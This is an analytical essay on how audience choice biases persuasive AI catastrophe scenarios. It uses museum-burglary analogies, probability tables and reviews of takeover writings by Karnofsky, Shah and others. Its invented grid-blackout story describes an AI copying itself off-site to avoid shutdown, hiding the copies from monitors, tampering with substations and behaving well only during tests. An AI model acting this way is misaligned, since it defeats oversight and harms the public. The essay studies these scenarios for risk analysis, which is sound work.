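# How the intended audience biases persuasive risk scenarios

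## What is a risk scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A risk scenario is a concrete, step-by-step story of how a harm could come about. Safety engineers write them about reactors, military planners write them about wars, and researchers who worry about advanced AI write them about systems that escape human control. Many of the AI scenarios are written for a doubting reader, someone who starts out thinking that the danger is negligible or that people would handle it easily. A scenario is persuasive if its writer picks details at least partly to change a reader's mind or actions, and it can differ from what the writer thinks is most likely to happen. A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, which can be scored against what happens later.

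The word "scenario" comes from film and theatre, where it means a brief sketch of a plot. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, analysts borrowed it in the 1940s and 1950s for crisis exercises, most of them at the RAND Corporation. Participants received a sketch of a difficult but plausible situation and had to respond to it. The oil company Shell later brought the method into business planning. *Global-Change Scenarios* defines a scenario broadly, as a description of potential future conditions that helps people decide under uncertainty. Scenarios usually come in sets of two to seven. Their writers claim less confidence in them than forecasters claim in forecasts, but a scenario must still be likely enough to be worth busy people's time.

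Risk analysts use the term more narrowly. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define a risk scenario as "a logically ordered chain of events" from a single hazard, or source of danger, to a concrete harm. They want the writer to state the preconditions, the events in causal order, and the points where a barrier could hold or fail.

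In an invented example, a small city museum owns one valuable landscape painting. The hazard is a thief who wants it, the barriers are a night guard, an alarm and the police, and the harm is the loss of the painting. The thief is the attacker, the party whose actions cause the harm. The director, the guard and the police are defenders, the people and institutions that try to prevent it. In AI scenarios, the attacker is usually the AI system, and the defenders are its developers, governments and anyone else who could stop it.

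A threat model states who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and aims, against which defences. The museum's might describe two or three local burglars with crowbars, who want something they can sell fast, against one guard and an alarm that rings at the police station. It describes no events, and many different stories could fit it. Computer security makes a similar distinction between threat models and scenarios. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the *threat modeling* entry covers the attack and defence sides of whatever needs protecting, while the *threat scenario* entry describes a set of events, partly ordered in time, that trace back to some source.

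AI researchers are less tidy about it. On the forum LessWrong, where much discussion of AI alignment takes place, LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)* page defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out, which is really a risk scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers "risk modeling", on the grounds that "threat" implies a hostile party and some AI risks have no clear one. (A leaking roof can ruin a painting too.)

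The line between scenarios and forecasts is just as blurred in practice. OTexts' textbook page *Scenario forecasting* says that each scenario may have a low probability, while other forecasting methods aim at a likely outcome. But the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, noted that some studies use "scenario" for their best guess, and *AI 2027*, a long story about superhuman AI, names predictive accuracy as its goal. Readers therefore can't rely much on the label and have to find out what the writer is using the story for.

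### Five jobs, five burglaries

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computer scientists use scenarios, sorts them into predictive, explorative and normative ones. Catastrophe scenarios need a slightly finer division, because a writer may want to predict a catastrophe, show that one could happen, stress-test a plan, recommend a policy or move readers to act, and each purpose produces a different scenario.

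Suppose the museum's insurer wants a prediction. The story should then be the most ordinary break-in that fits the evidence:

> One night in winter, two local men force the fire door beside the car park. They grab the landscape because it hangs nearest, and they run when the alarm goes off. Police arrest them a month later, when they try to sell it.

A forecast succeeds if its probabilities match how often the event happens across many cases. Suppose the insurer estimates a 3% chance of such a break-in each year at each of several hundred similar museums. The estimate was good if about 3% of them suffer one each year, and wrong if the rate is well above or below that. One burglary at one museum proves little either way. Forecasters of advanced AI mostly cannot run this check yet. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,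 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Now the director announces that nobody could get the painting out of the building at night. A security consultant needs only one route to refute this:

> A visitor slips into the cleaners' cupboard before closing and waits for the guard to start the two o'clock round. She lifts the landscape painting off its hook and walks out through the fire door, which opens from the inside without a key.

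This is an existence argument, meant to show that at least one workable path to the harm exists, not how likely that path is. It succeeds if every step could really happen in that building. If the guard checks the cupboard at closing time, the argument fails, but that doesn't rule out a route through the skylight or the loading bay. The objection that hardly anyone would hide in a cupboard is a good one against a prediction but irrelevant to this argument.

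A director who wants to stress-test the security plan will write something nastier:

> Four professionals arrive one evening with a floor plan and a jammer that blocks the alarm's radio signal. A storm has cut the power. The nearest patrol car is twenty-five minutes away.

The director has made several worst-case assumptions, each a decision to reason as if an uncertain matter turns out as badly as it could. The museum could go further and hire a red team, a group that plays the attacker so that the staff can test their defences. The exercise succeeds if it finds a weakness that someone can fix, such as an alarm with no backup battery. It fails if the test is so easy that any plan would pass or so hard that none could, and adding the storm to the jammer comes close to making it too hard.

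Probability matters less for this purpose. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners argue about how likely a contingency is but prepare for it without waiting to agree. They add that planning for hard cases often produces tools that also work in easy ones. They base this on experience, but *Polyscene* (2026) reports mixed evidence that scenario planning in general counters biases such as tunnel vision.

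A recommendation looks different again, because the defenders now do what the writer thinks they should:

> In March the museum moves the landscape to an inner room and hires a second guard. The next winter, burglars force the fire door and find a bare corridor. They run when the guard downstairs calls the police.

The story has not failed if the museum never hires the guard. It should be judged on whether the policy would work, whether the museum could afford it, and whether it would work better than a stronger door. The typical error is to assume conditions that make the policy succeed, such as guards who never fall ill and burglars who never look in the inner room. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a policy scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. It describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Planners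 often write such scenarios by starting from a future they want and working backwards to find a path to it. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program warns that analysts who badly want the goal may, knowingly or not, make the path look easy.

Finally, a curator wants money for security from trustees who cannot imagine anyone robbing so small a museum. They are doubting readers, and the curator writes for them:

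> Thieves spend a year studying a museum. The guard is awake, the alarm works and the police arrive in six minutes, but the thieves load a landscape painting into their van in five. The children who come to draw the painting on Saturday find it gone.

All the defences work in this version, so the trustees cannot reply that the guard would have noticed. The curator is making an even-then argument, that if the harm happens even against strong defences, it happens more easily against weak ones. The curator counts the story as a success if the trustees approve the money, but a false story could achieve that as well as a true one. A stricter test is whether the trustees end up with a more accurate picture of the danger and spend on the right things. The curator fails this test if the trustees buy protection against master thieves but leave the weak lock on the fire door. A related abuse, which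 the Program also mentions, is using a scenario to justify a decision someone has already made for other reasons.

One text can serve several of these purposes, and its readers may disagree about which. A trustee who answers the curator with "no crew would spend a year on us" is judging a persuasive story as if it were a prediction. The trustee may well be right that no crew would do this but still be wrong about how vulnerable the museum is.

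### What detail does to probability

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the rule that governs any story with steps. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose the curator's crew has decided to try. It must get in unseen, reach the painting, free it from the wall, get back out, and drive off before the police come. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that they all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to work.

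More detail lowers the probability further. If the story also puts the theft on a Tuesday, and the crew is equally likely to choose any night of the week, the probability falls below 5%. The added detail could not have raised it, because every Tuesday theft is also a theft. A detailed story is therefore always less probable than its outline, unless the added details are certain.

A scenario can be useful even though its exact sequence of events is very unlikely. The same is true of every detailed story, including the ones that come true. A police report on a real burglary would have seemed very improbable a year earlier. Risk analysts therefore assign probabilities to groups of stories. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a list of triplets, each with a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. It notes that the scenarios are really categories,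 so "pipe break" includes breaks of many kinds and sizes. Similarly, the museum's list would have one entry for thieves who come in by the fire door, whichever night they come and whatever van they use.

The 33% is also a conditional probability, the chance of an event given stated assumptions. Here the assumption is that this crew tries to steal the painting. The overall probability has to include the chance that they try. If that chance is 6% this year, the probability that the crew takes the painting is 0.06 × 0.33, or about 2%. A trustee who hears "33%" and concludes that the painting has a one-in-three chance of being stolen this year has ignored the assumption.

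A trustee who hears "2%" and relaxes makes a different mistake, because that figure covers only one crew and one plan. Suppose the museum's list has fifteen entries, including the skylight, a bribed guard, a fake delivery and the visitor in the cupboard, and each has a 2% chance of being how the painting is stolen this year. Unless it is recovered and stolen again, the painting can be stolen only once, so the chances add up to 30%. A trustee can therefore consider each scenario unlikely and still think the painting is in real danger.

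No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known American analysis of nuclear accidents, said they were worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick grant the point and propose adding a row called "other", with its own probability. They say we always have one piece of evidence about that row, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. How reassuring this is depends on the length of the record. It is some reassurance for a museum that has stood for a century, but almost none for one that opened last month.

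The multiplication goes wrong if the analyst forgets that the second probability must be the probability given the first event. Say the alarm fails on 10% of nights and the cameras fail on 10%. If the failures are independent, both systems are down on 1% of nights. But if both run on the same power supply, the cameras may be down on 80% of the nights when the alarm is, and then both are down on 8% of nights. Paté-Cornell treats such dependence as a critical part of the calculation. The problem is worse when attackers learn. Burglars who find the fire door bolted, for example, can try the skylight. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker's first hundred failures shape the next attempt, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the risk.

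Conditional figures are often more useful for making decisions. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. The trustees need to know how hiring a second guard would change the 30%. If the guard halves the chance on five of the fifteen routes, the total drops to 25%, and they can weigh that five-point reduction against the guard's salary. This calculation needs both scenarios and numbers, which is why *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends combining scenario building with estimates of likelihood and severity.

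*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, gives AI threat models the same two-part structure. A development model explains how people come to build AGI (here, loosely, a powerful AI system), and a risk model explains how that AGI leads to existential catastrophe. In the museum example, the development model would explain where a crew with a jammer and a year to spare comes from, and the risk model would explain how the crew gets the painting out.

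Shah complained that researchers tended to have either a risk model or an account of how AGI would be built, but not both. The old idea of AI as a "utility maximizer", a system that pursues a fixed goal as effectively as it can and so seeks power and resources, came with a risk model but no account of how anyone would build such a system. Shah could not say how likely it was. Training neural networks on language, or by trial and error in simulated environments, was a plausible route to AGI but came with no account of how it would lead to catastrophe. Shah offered a candidate scenario with both parts, in which networks trained on many tasks acquire general skills, the world changes, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Shah still concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples, and insisted that both parts must describe the same AGI. A risk model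 alone gives at most the chance of catastrophe if a particular kind of system exists. Multiplying that by the chance that people build a different, tamer system does not give the risk from either one.

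## Why does writing for a doubting reader make attackers and defenders stronger?

Anyone who writes an AI risk scenario has to decide how capable to make the AI system and how careful to make the people around it. The writer can settle this by asking what is most likely, or by asking what readers will object to. According to *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a LessWrong post (ASI is artificial superintelligence), many well-known takeover stories look like answers to a reader who thinks that competent humans would stop the AI. The defenders in them are at least fairly competent, so the attacker has to be very capable. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

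1. The reader doubts the harm because they expect people to prevent it.
2. The writer wants to change this reader's mind.
3. Granting the objection is easier than disputing it, so the writer puts the defence the reader has in mind into the story.
4. The story must still end in harm.
5. Getting past a better defence takes a more capable attacker.

If all five claims hold, both sides end up stronger than in the writer's own best guess. The claim about what is easiest for the writer is weak because the writer can instead dispute the reader's objection with evidence that people are careless. The claim about what it takes to beat a defence is also weak, since an attacker that is no cleverer can sometimes beat a better defence through more copies of itself or more luck.

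### Four objections to a blackout

Here is an invented scenario, in the form its writer finds most believable:

> A power company lets an AI system run a city's grid. Training has left the system with a crude habit of supplying its own servers first. During a January cold snap, it cuts power to the city to keep those servers running. Nobody has read its logs since autumn. The staff no longer know how to run the grid by hand, so the blackout lasts three weeks.

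The doubting reader objects, "They would just unplug it," so the writer adds a night-shift engineer who switches the system off within ten minutes. For the blackout to continue, the system must already have copied itself to servers elsewhere that can access the grid's controls. The writer has turned a system that only had a bad habit into one that expects people to switch it off and prepares for that.

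The reader now objects that somebody would have noticed the copying, so the writer adds a security team that inspects all the data leaving the building. The system therefore has to know what the team looks for and disguise the copy as routine backups, which means it must now be able to deceive people too.

A doubting reader might object that the engineers would disconnect the grid from the internet and run it by hand, so the writer gives the power company a crew that practises this every month. To beat the crew, the system must already have tampered with equipment in dozens of substations, which means breaking into machines from several manufacturers without setting off an alarm.

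Finally, the reader points out that no regulator would let an untested system run a grid. The writer adds a year of tests with simulated cold snaps, so the system now has to recognise every test, behave well in all of them, and wait for the year to end.

The revisions kept little of the first draft except the weather and the three weeks. The negligent company is now exemplary, and the scheduler, which was only faulty, is now a patient saboteur. Each revision added one more thing the attacker had to get right. In the first draft, the obvious remedy was for the company to read its logs and train a crew. In the last draft it already does both, and a reader may well conclude that nobody should build such a system at all.

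Yet none of the four objections showed that the first draft was unlikely. "They would just unplug it" is a claim about what the staff of one company would do on a January night. The writer could have answered it with the safety record of similar companies, but chose to concede the point.

### What the even-then argument needs

The writer of the last version can still tell the reader that if this happens to an exemplary company, it can happen to an ordinary one. This even-then argument is valid if better defences never raise the risk. For any one attacker, that means:

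P(harm given weak defences) ≥ P(harm given strong defences)

Military analysts taught the same move in the 1950s. Isegoria's blog post *An ingenious analyst can often discover exciting and brilliant but “obvious” things* (2017) reprints advice from *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, which Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann wrote at RAND in 1957. Kahn and Mann tell analysts to "bend over backwards to hurt our system" by accepting their opponents' assumptions wherever they can, and to show that the recommendation still holds. They call this an *a fortiori* argument. Analysts use it in the second stage of their work, after they have found out what they want to recommend and are looking for the material that will convince "a hostile and disbelieving, but intelligent audience".

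The formula compares two defences against the *same* attacker, but the blackout writer changed the attacker. The last draft supports the claim that a system able to fake its way through a year of tests could also defeat a company that never reads its logs, which hardly anyone would deny. It does not support the writer's original belief that a crude scheduler could black out the city. A reader can accept the last draft, decide that such a system is decades away, and feel safe about the scheduler the company installed last month. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* mentions this false sense of security as one reason to write about weaker systems.

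*A House of Dynamite* (2025), a film directed by Kathryn Bigelow, avoids the problem. A single nuclear missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago, the interceptors miss it, and the president has less than twenty minutes to decide how to respond. In the podcast interview *“A House of Dynamite” Writer on How Nuclear War Works* (Bateman and Oppenheim, 2025), the screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, describes the president as "the best case scenario, a thoughtful, serious person", who still faces an impossible decision. The host, Jon Bateman, adds that a real attack by Russia or China could involve a large wave of missiles, and Oppenheim replies that the United States has fewer than fifty interceptors. So the film pairs strong defenders with a small attack. If one missile overwhelms even a good president, a larger attack on a worse-led country would too. An even-then argument applies to the most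 cases when the writer makes the attacker as weak as possible and the defenders as strong as possible.

Kahn and Mann also describe break-even analysis, which is useful when the analyst cannot grant everything. The analyst works out which assumptions would make two options equally good, then asks the audience whether those assumptions are reasonable. The blackout writer could have done something similar by keeping the crude scheduler and improving the company step by step until the blackout no longer happened. If reading the logs once a week were enough to prevent it, the writer and reader would only disagree about whether power companies read their logs that often, which can be checked.

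### When a better defence makes things worse

The condition that better defences never raise the risk can fail. Suppose an untested system has a 10% chance of a serious fault in its first winter. The company doesn't trust the system, so it keeps its manual crew, and only 20% of serious faults turn into long blackouts. The chance of a long blackout is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Now suppose the company first tests the system for a year, which cuts the chance of a serious fault to 4%. The results reassure the company, so it dismisses the crew, and 90% of serious faults become long blackouts. The chance of a long blackout rises to 0.04 × 0.90, or 3.6%, even though the tests made faults less likely. A writer who argued "it happened even to a company that tested for a year, so it would happen more easily to one that didn't" would be wrong about this company.

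Real defences can backfire too. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarises three ways Sagan identified in which extra guards could reduce security. An added guard might be a thief's accomplice or otherwise bring down the whole system (common-mode error), guards might leave the work to one another (social shirking), and managers who feel safer might take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simplified security system, and the results supported two of the three, including common-mode error. The simulation can show that the effect is possible, but not how often it happens at real sites.

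False confidence is a particular worry with AI because the defence may itself be an AI system. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* cites the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who thinks that in the most typical path to disaster, early AI systems produce plausible but inadequate safety research, and people believe they have solved the problem and build a more powerful system. If Wentworth is right, a company with an impressive automated safety team could be in more danger than one that has no such team but is suitably wary of its own product.

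One could save the even-then argument by defining a strong defence as one that lowers the risk after people have reacted to it. The condition then holds by definition, but to show that a defence is strong, the writer has to describe what people stopped doing once they had the tests, crews and alarms, as well as listing them.

### Why writers spare the defenders

Unread logs may be the most believable cause of the blackout, but a writer has reasons to avoid them. The readers are often the defenders themselves, such as engineers, executives and officials who could act on an AI scenario, and a story that portrays them as fools gives them an easy excuse to stop reading.

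Writers may also depend on the defenders for their material. In *A conversation with Kathryn Bigelow, director of ‘A House of Dynamite’* (Mecklin, 2025), Oppenheim told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that officers from STRATCOM, the US command responsible for nuclear forces, were on set almost every day while the STRATCOM scenes were filmed. A former director of the White House Situation Room also advised the production. Oppenheim told Bateman that these people are, almost without exception, responsible and serious, and that they deserve an accurate portrait. A writer might say this out of gratitude, or because he had met them and found it true.

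The respectful portrait did not prevent complaints, because the interceptors still missed. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs them, wrote an internal memo about the film so that its leaders would not be "surprised" by the topic. In it, officials wrote that the misses were there for the drama and that real tests "tell a vastly different story", with a success rate of 100%, according to The Washington Times (2025). But *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the agency had run only three such tests in the past decade, and that about half of the twenty intercept tests over 25 years had failed, even under simplified conditions. Defenders have made this kind of denial before. *Fail-Safe*, a 1960s nuclear thriller, ends with a title card giving the Defense Department's position that its safeguards ensure such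 events "cannot happen".

Other viewers disagreed about whether the film's defenders were competent. *A House of Dynamite's gritty realism is all nonsense*, a review reposted on Newswav, objects to the film's cleaned-up political world and sees limited value in asking what would happen if even capable people failed. The Washington Examiner's *A House of Dynamite gets a lot wrong. A lot* (2025) suggests the title "a House of Dolts". A writer who adds competent defenders to satisfy one reader cannot count on the next reader seeing them as competent.

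If carelessness causes the disaster, readers can also reply that people should take more care. Mecklin raised a version of this with the filmmakers, saying some nuclear experts feared that viewers would watch the interceptors miss and conclude that America needed better ones, such as the Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. Bigelow answered that a $300 billion system would still not be infallible. Oppenheim said that belief in a perfect shield had given people "false comfort" for years, and that the physics might never allow one. Both wanted viewers to think about having fewer weapons, and a story about a badly maintained interceptor would not have led them to do so. Unread logs are a similarly inconvenient cause for the blackout writer if the lesson should be that nobody builds such a system.

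They may still be the true cause, however, and a scenario that omits them to be persuasive can also omit a cheap remedy. For example, the low-competence post lists, among its neglected possibilities, a company that leaves out a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs. If a writer replaces that company with an exemplary one, readers won't learn that spending the extra 2% might have prevented the harm.

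Finally, real carelessness can seem as implausible as bad fiction. The same post describes a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward, the training signal that marks which outputs are good. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible, and the team slept through the whole training run. The post admits that work on such scenarios looks "a bit unserious" and warns that researchers might neglect a real danger for that reason.

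### Readers who doubt the machine

The doubting reader described so far believes in powerful AI but doubts that people would be careless with it. Many readers can easily imagine a careless company but don't believe that software could outwit humanity. Making the attacker more capable only confirms their suspicion that the story is fantasy, so a writer who wants to persuade them has to make the attacker less capable.

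In "AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined" (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises the usual argument that AI could defeat humanity and then sets it aside. In that argument, a superintelligent system invents new weapons and manipulates people at will. The AIs in Karnofsky's main argument have no bodies and can do whatever a human could do working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky compares their skills to those of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders.

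They are dangerous because there are so many of them. Karnofsky assumes, for illustration, that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky says is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and multiply.

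Karnofsky also openly assumes that the AIs are hostile and coordinated. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and to consider only whether the AIs would win. To the objection that people could switch off the servers, he replies that the AIs could recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, giving them a headquarters that looks like any other business.

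Later in the essay, the defenders become more careful and allow human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computing power, so the scenario no longer starts with hundreds of millions of copies. The danger now comes from a single system that can break into enough servers, find helpers and make money without anyone noticing. Better defenders again require a more capable individual attacker, although the essay was designed to avoid needing one.

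Karnofsky gave reasons for this design the following year in a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He advised anyone sceptical about "smart" AI to "just forget about it", because the whole case for concern could be made without it. Worries about superintelligence might be justified, he said, but they "can sideline people". Rob Wiblin, the host, agreed that many people stop listening when they hear the word. So Karnofsky left superintelligence out of the main argument partly because of how readers react to it, although he thought AI might really achieve it.

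*A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a reply to Karnofsky and two other writers, argues that extra thinkers would not speed up science and weapons development nearly as much as these writers suppose. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in progress. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from its first design to large-scale production, and a hostile AI would also need factories, materials and repeated tests, preferably in secret. The objection is strong for a new weapon but much weaker for work that needs only a computer, such as breaking into servers. To answer it, a writer would have to weaken the attacker again, perhaps by leaving out new weapons.

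MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) disputes the optimist's picture of the defenders instead of building a stronger attacker to beat them. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for many years and wrote the essay against optimists, but the argument does not depend on AI seizing control. The essay urges readers to start from the world as it is and "play the video forward" without adding convenient miracles. The premise that granting an objection is easier therefore doesn't describe every writer.

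### Other explanations for capable attackers

A capable attacker in a published scenario is weak evidence of audience pressure, because the writer may simply expect AI systems to be that capable. Even *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* allows that high-competence stories may be more realistic, and that taking over the world may require abilities far beyond ours. One commenter on the post also argues that a disaster big enough to kill everyone is much less likely without superintelligence. Anyone who sets out to write about human extinction will therefore tend to choose a strong attacker, whoever the readers are.

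Storytelling habits are another possible cause, since a dangerous opponent makes a better story than a faulty scheduler. Missile Defense Agency officials explained the film's missed interception this way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, has called the powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators a "stereotyped image" and thinks failure will probably look different. Writers can resist the habit, as in *Slopworld 2035*, a story about the dangers of mediocre AI. Its author thinks the story is very unlikely to come true, but in some respects likelier than the typical doomsday scenario.

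Christiano has also suggested that concrete stories of AI catastrophe are rare because they take a long time to write, are almost certain to be wrong, and contain mistakes that any expert can spot. Christiano said it is not clear what one does with such a story, though it might be "a bit of a public good", useful to sceptics among others. If persuading sceptics is one of the few rewards for this work, the published stories may lean towards persuasion even if no writer changes a detail to suit a reader, because researchers with other aims would write something else.

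One could first compare a writer's scenarios with the same writer's forecasts to tell these explanations apart. If the forecasts contain equally capable attackers and equally careful defenders, the writer probably just expects them. A gap would rule that out, but it would not prove that the audience was responsible. Christiano warned at the start of one failure story that society handles AI more competently in it than he expects. He gave several reasons for the plot, including an interest in one particular way that training can go wrong, but he did not mention impressing doubters. Competence is also hard to measure. The low-competence post lists *AI 2027* among the stories with fairly competent defenders, but a commenter reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, does not consider its US government competent.

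Drafts would be better evidence, particularly with the reviewers' comments. If a reviewer wrote "they would notice" and the next draft contained both a security team and an AI that evades it, the objection probably caused the change. Statements like Karnofsky's also help identify the cause, because a taste for strong villains cannot explain why a writer who takes superintelligence seriously would leave it out.

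Researchers could test the audience's effect by asking writers for scenarios with the same ending and randomly assigning each writer a reader: someone who trusts companies to catch a dangerous AI, someone who thinks AI will never be very capable, or a forecaster who will score only the story's accuracy. If writers describe what they expect, the attackers should be about equally capable in all three groups. If writers habitually make villains strong, the attackers in every group should be more capable than the writers actually expect. If writers adjust to their audience, the attackers should be most capable in stories for readers who trust the companies and least capable in stories for readers who doubt AI will be very capable.

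## Does such a scenario overstate or understate the risk?

A persuasive scenario can overstate or understate the risk, depending on what the reader infers from it. The last draft of the blackout story pairs a patient saboteur with an exemplary power company. One reader may conclude that a disaster requiring so much cunning will almost never happen, while another may conclude that disaster is likely if even this company fails.

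We can check both conclusions with some invented numbers. Suppose an AI system attacks with low, medium or high capability, and the defences it meets are weak, ordinary or strong. The percentages in the row and column labels give the chance of each level, and for now we assume that capability and defences don't affect each other. The cells give the chance of catastrophe for each pairing.

| | Weak defence (50%) | Ordinary defence (40%) | Strong defence (10%) |
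|---|---|---|---|
| Low attacker (60%) | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium attacker (30%) | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| High attacker (10%) | 90% | 60% | 30% |

A pairing's contribution to the total risk is the chance of the attacker times the chance of the defence times the chance of catastrophe given that pairing. A medium attacker against weak defences, for example, adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

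| Percentage points of risk | Weak defence | Ordinary defence | Strong defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low attacker | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Medium attacker | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 7.23 |
| High attacker | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Total | 12.0 | 3.6 | 0.33 | 15.93 |

The total risk is 15.9%, and three quarters of it comes from cases with weak defences. A writer addressing a sceptical reader will tend to choose a scenario from the bottom right cell, where defences are strong, because the reader would object to one that assumed weak defences. That cell accounts for about 2% of the risk.

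Suppose three people read the printed story and know the numbers behind it. An insurer treats the story as the only way a catastrophe can happen. The insurer therefore multiplies the probabilities of a high attacker (0.1), strong defences (0.1) and then a catastrophe (0.30) to get 0.3%, about a fiftieth of the true figure. A journalist reads that even an exemplary company has a 30% chance of catastrophe and reports 30% as the overall risk, nearly twice the true figure. Like the museum trustee who heard "33%", the journalist has ignored the assumption behind the number, which here is a high attacker.

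An official who uses the even-then argument correctly reasons that high attackers cause a catastrophe at least 30% of the time whatever the defences, so the total risk is at least 0.1 × 0.30 = 3%. This lower bound is valid, but the true risk is 15.9%, about five times as high. High attackers account for 7.2 percentage points of it, because they usually meet worse defences than those in the story. The other 8.7 points come from low and medium attackers, which the story leaves out.

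### Which cell should a writer print?

Any cell gives a lower bound of this kind, as long as more capable attackers and weaker defences never reduce the danger. The bound is the cell's chance of catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the attacker is at least that capable and the defences are no better. A story about a medium attacker and weak defences gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 8%, the highest bound in the table, so on these numbers it is the better story to publish.

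The 8% bound holds only for a reader who accepts that defences are weak half the time, which many doubting readers deny. A reader who gives weak defences a 2% chance gets a bound of only 0.3% from that story. The same reader still gets 3% from the printed story, because that bound doesn't depend on how common weak defences are.

For such a reader, the printed cell may even be the right one to worry about. If defences are strong 90% of the time, ordinary 8% and weak 2%, the total risk falls to 4.2%, and about 65% of it lies in the bottom right cell. So two people can disagree about whether a scenario is representative while agreeing about everything except how often companies are careless. (A reader who doubts the machine is a different matter. Someone who gives the high attacker one chance in a thousand gets a bound of 0.03% from the printed story.)

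### What the printed cell does to priorities

Errors in the total matter less if everyone buys the right protection anyway, but in this example they may not. Turning every weak defence into an ordinary one cuts the total risk from 15.9% to 8.4%. A measure that helps only in the printed cell cuts it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The writer can fairly reply that few measures are so narrow. A measure that halved the chance of catastrophe across the whole bottom row would cut the total risk by 3.6 percentage points, twelve times the most that the narrow measure could. The writer may also want readers to conclude that nobody should build the high attacker. If developers built a medium one instead, the total risk would fall to 11.1%. That is a substantial reduction, but repairing weak defences would reduce the risk more, and doing both would bring it down to 3.6%.

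However, the table doesn't include costs. Training a manual crew is presumably cheaper than persuading every company in the world not to build something, but the probabilities don't show this.

For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a much more detailed counterpart to this table in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable state hackers, with a type of target and a method. For each scenario they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They favoured attacks with a long record over unusual ones. In two pairs of scenarios, they kept the attacker and method the same but changed the size of the target, for example from a small firm to a large one in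 a ransomware attack, to see whether AI helps criminals move on to better-defended victims.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and disagreement among their experts is one reason for caution. The nine human experts who assessed one of the scenarios disagreed much more about AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about its effect on the chances of success. Some of this is unavoidable, because a probability can't exceed 100% and a count can. But it is a problem for learning about risk from stories, because a story about one attack mostly concerns whether the attack could succeed and gives little information about how often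 anyone tries.

### When attackers and defences go together

I assumed above that attacker and defence are independent, which is convenient but doubtful.

That assumption can be wrong in either direction. High attackers may face worse defences than average if a company skimps on safety in the race to build the most capable system, or better ones if developers take more care with a system that frightens them.

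In the two extreme cases, high attackers meet either only weak defences or only strong ones. Both cases keep the overall chances of each attacker and each defence the same, and share the remaining defences proportionally between low and medium attackers. If high attackers meet only weak defences, the total risk rises to 17.0% and the printed cell contributes nothing. If they meet only strong defences, the total falls to 12.7% and the printed cell accounts for 24% of it. The printed story is therefore irrelevant in the first case and important in the second, although the total differs by only a few percentage points. The official's 3% bound holds in both cases.

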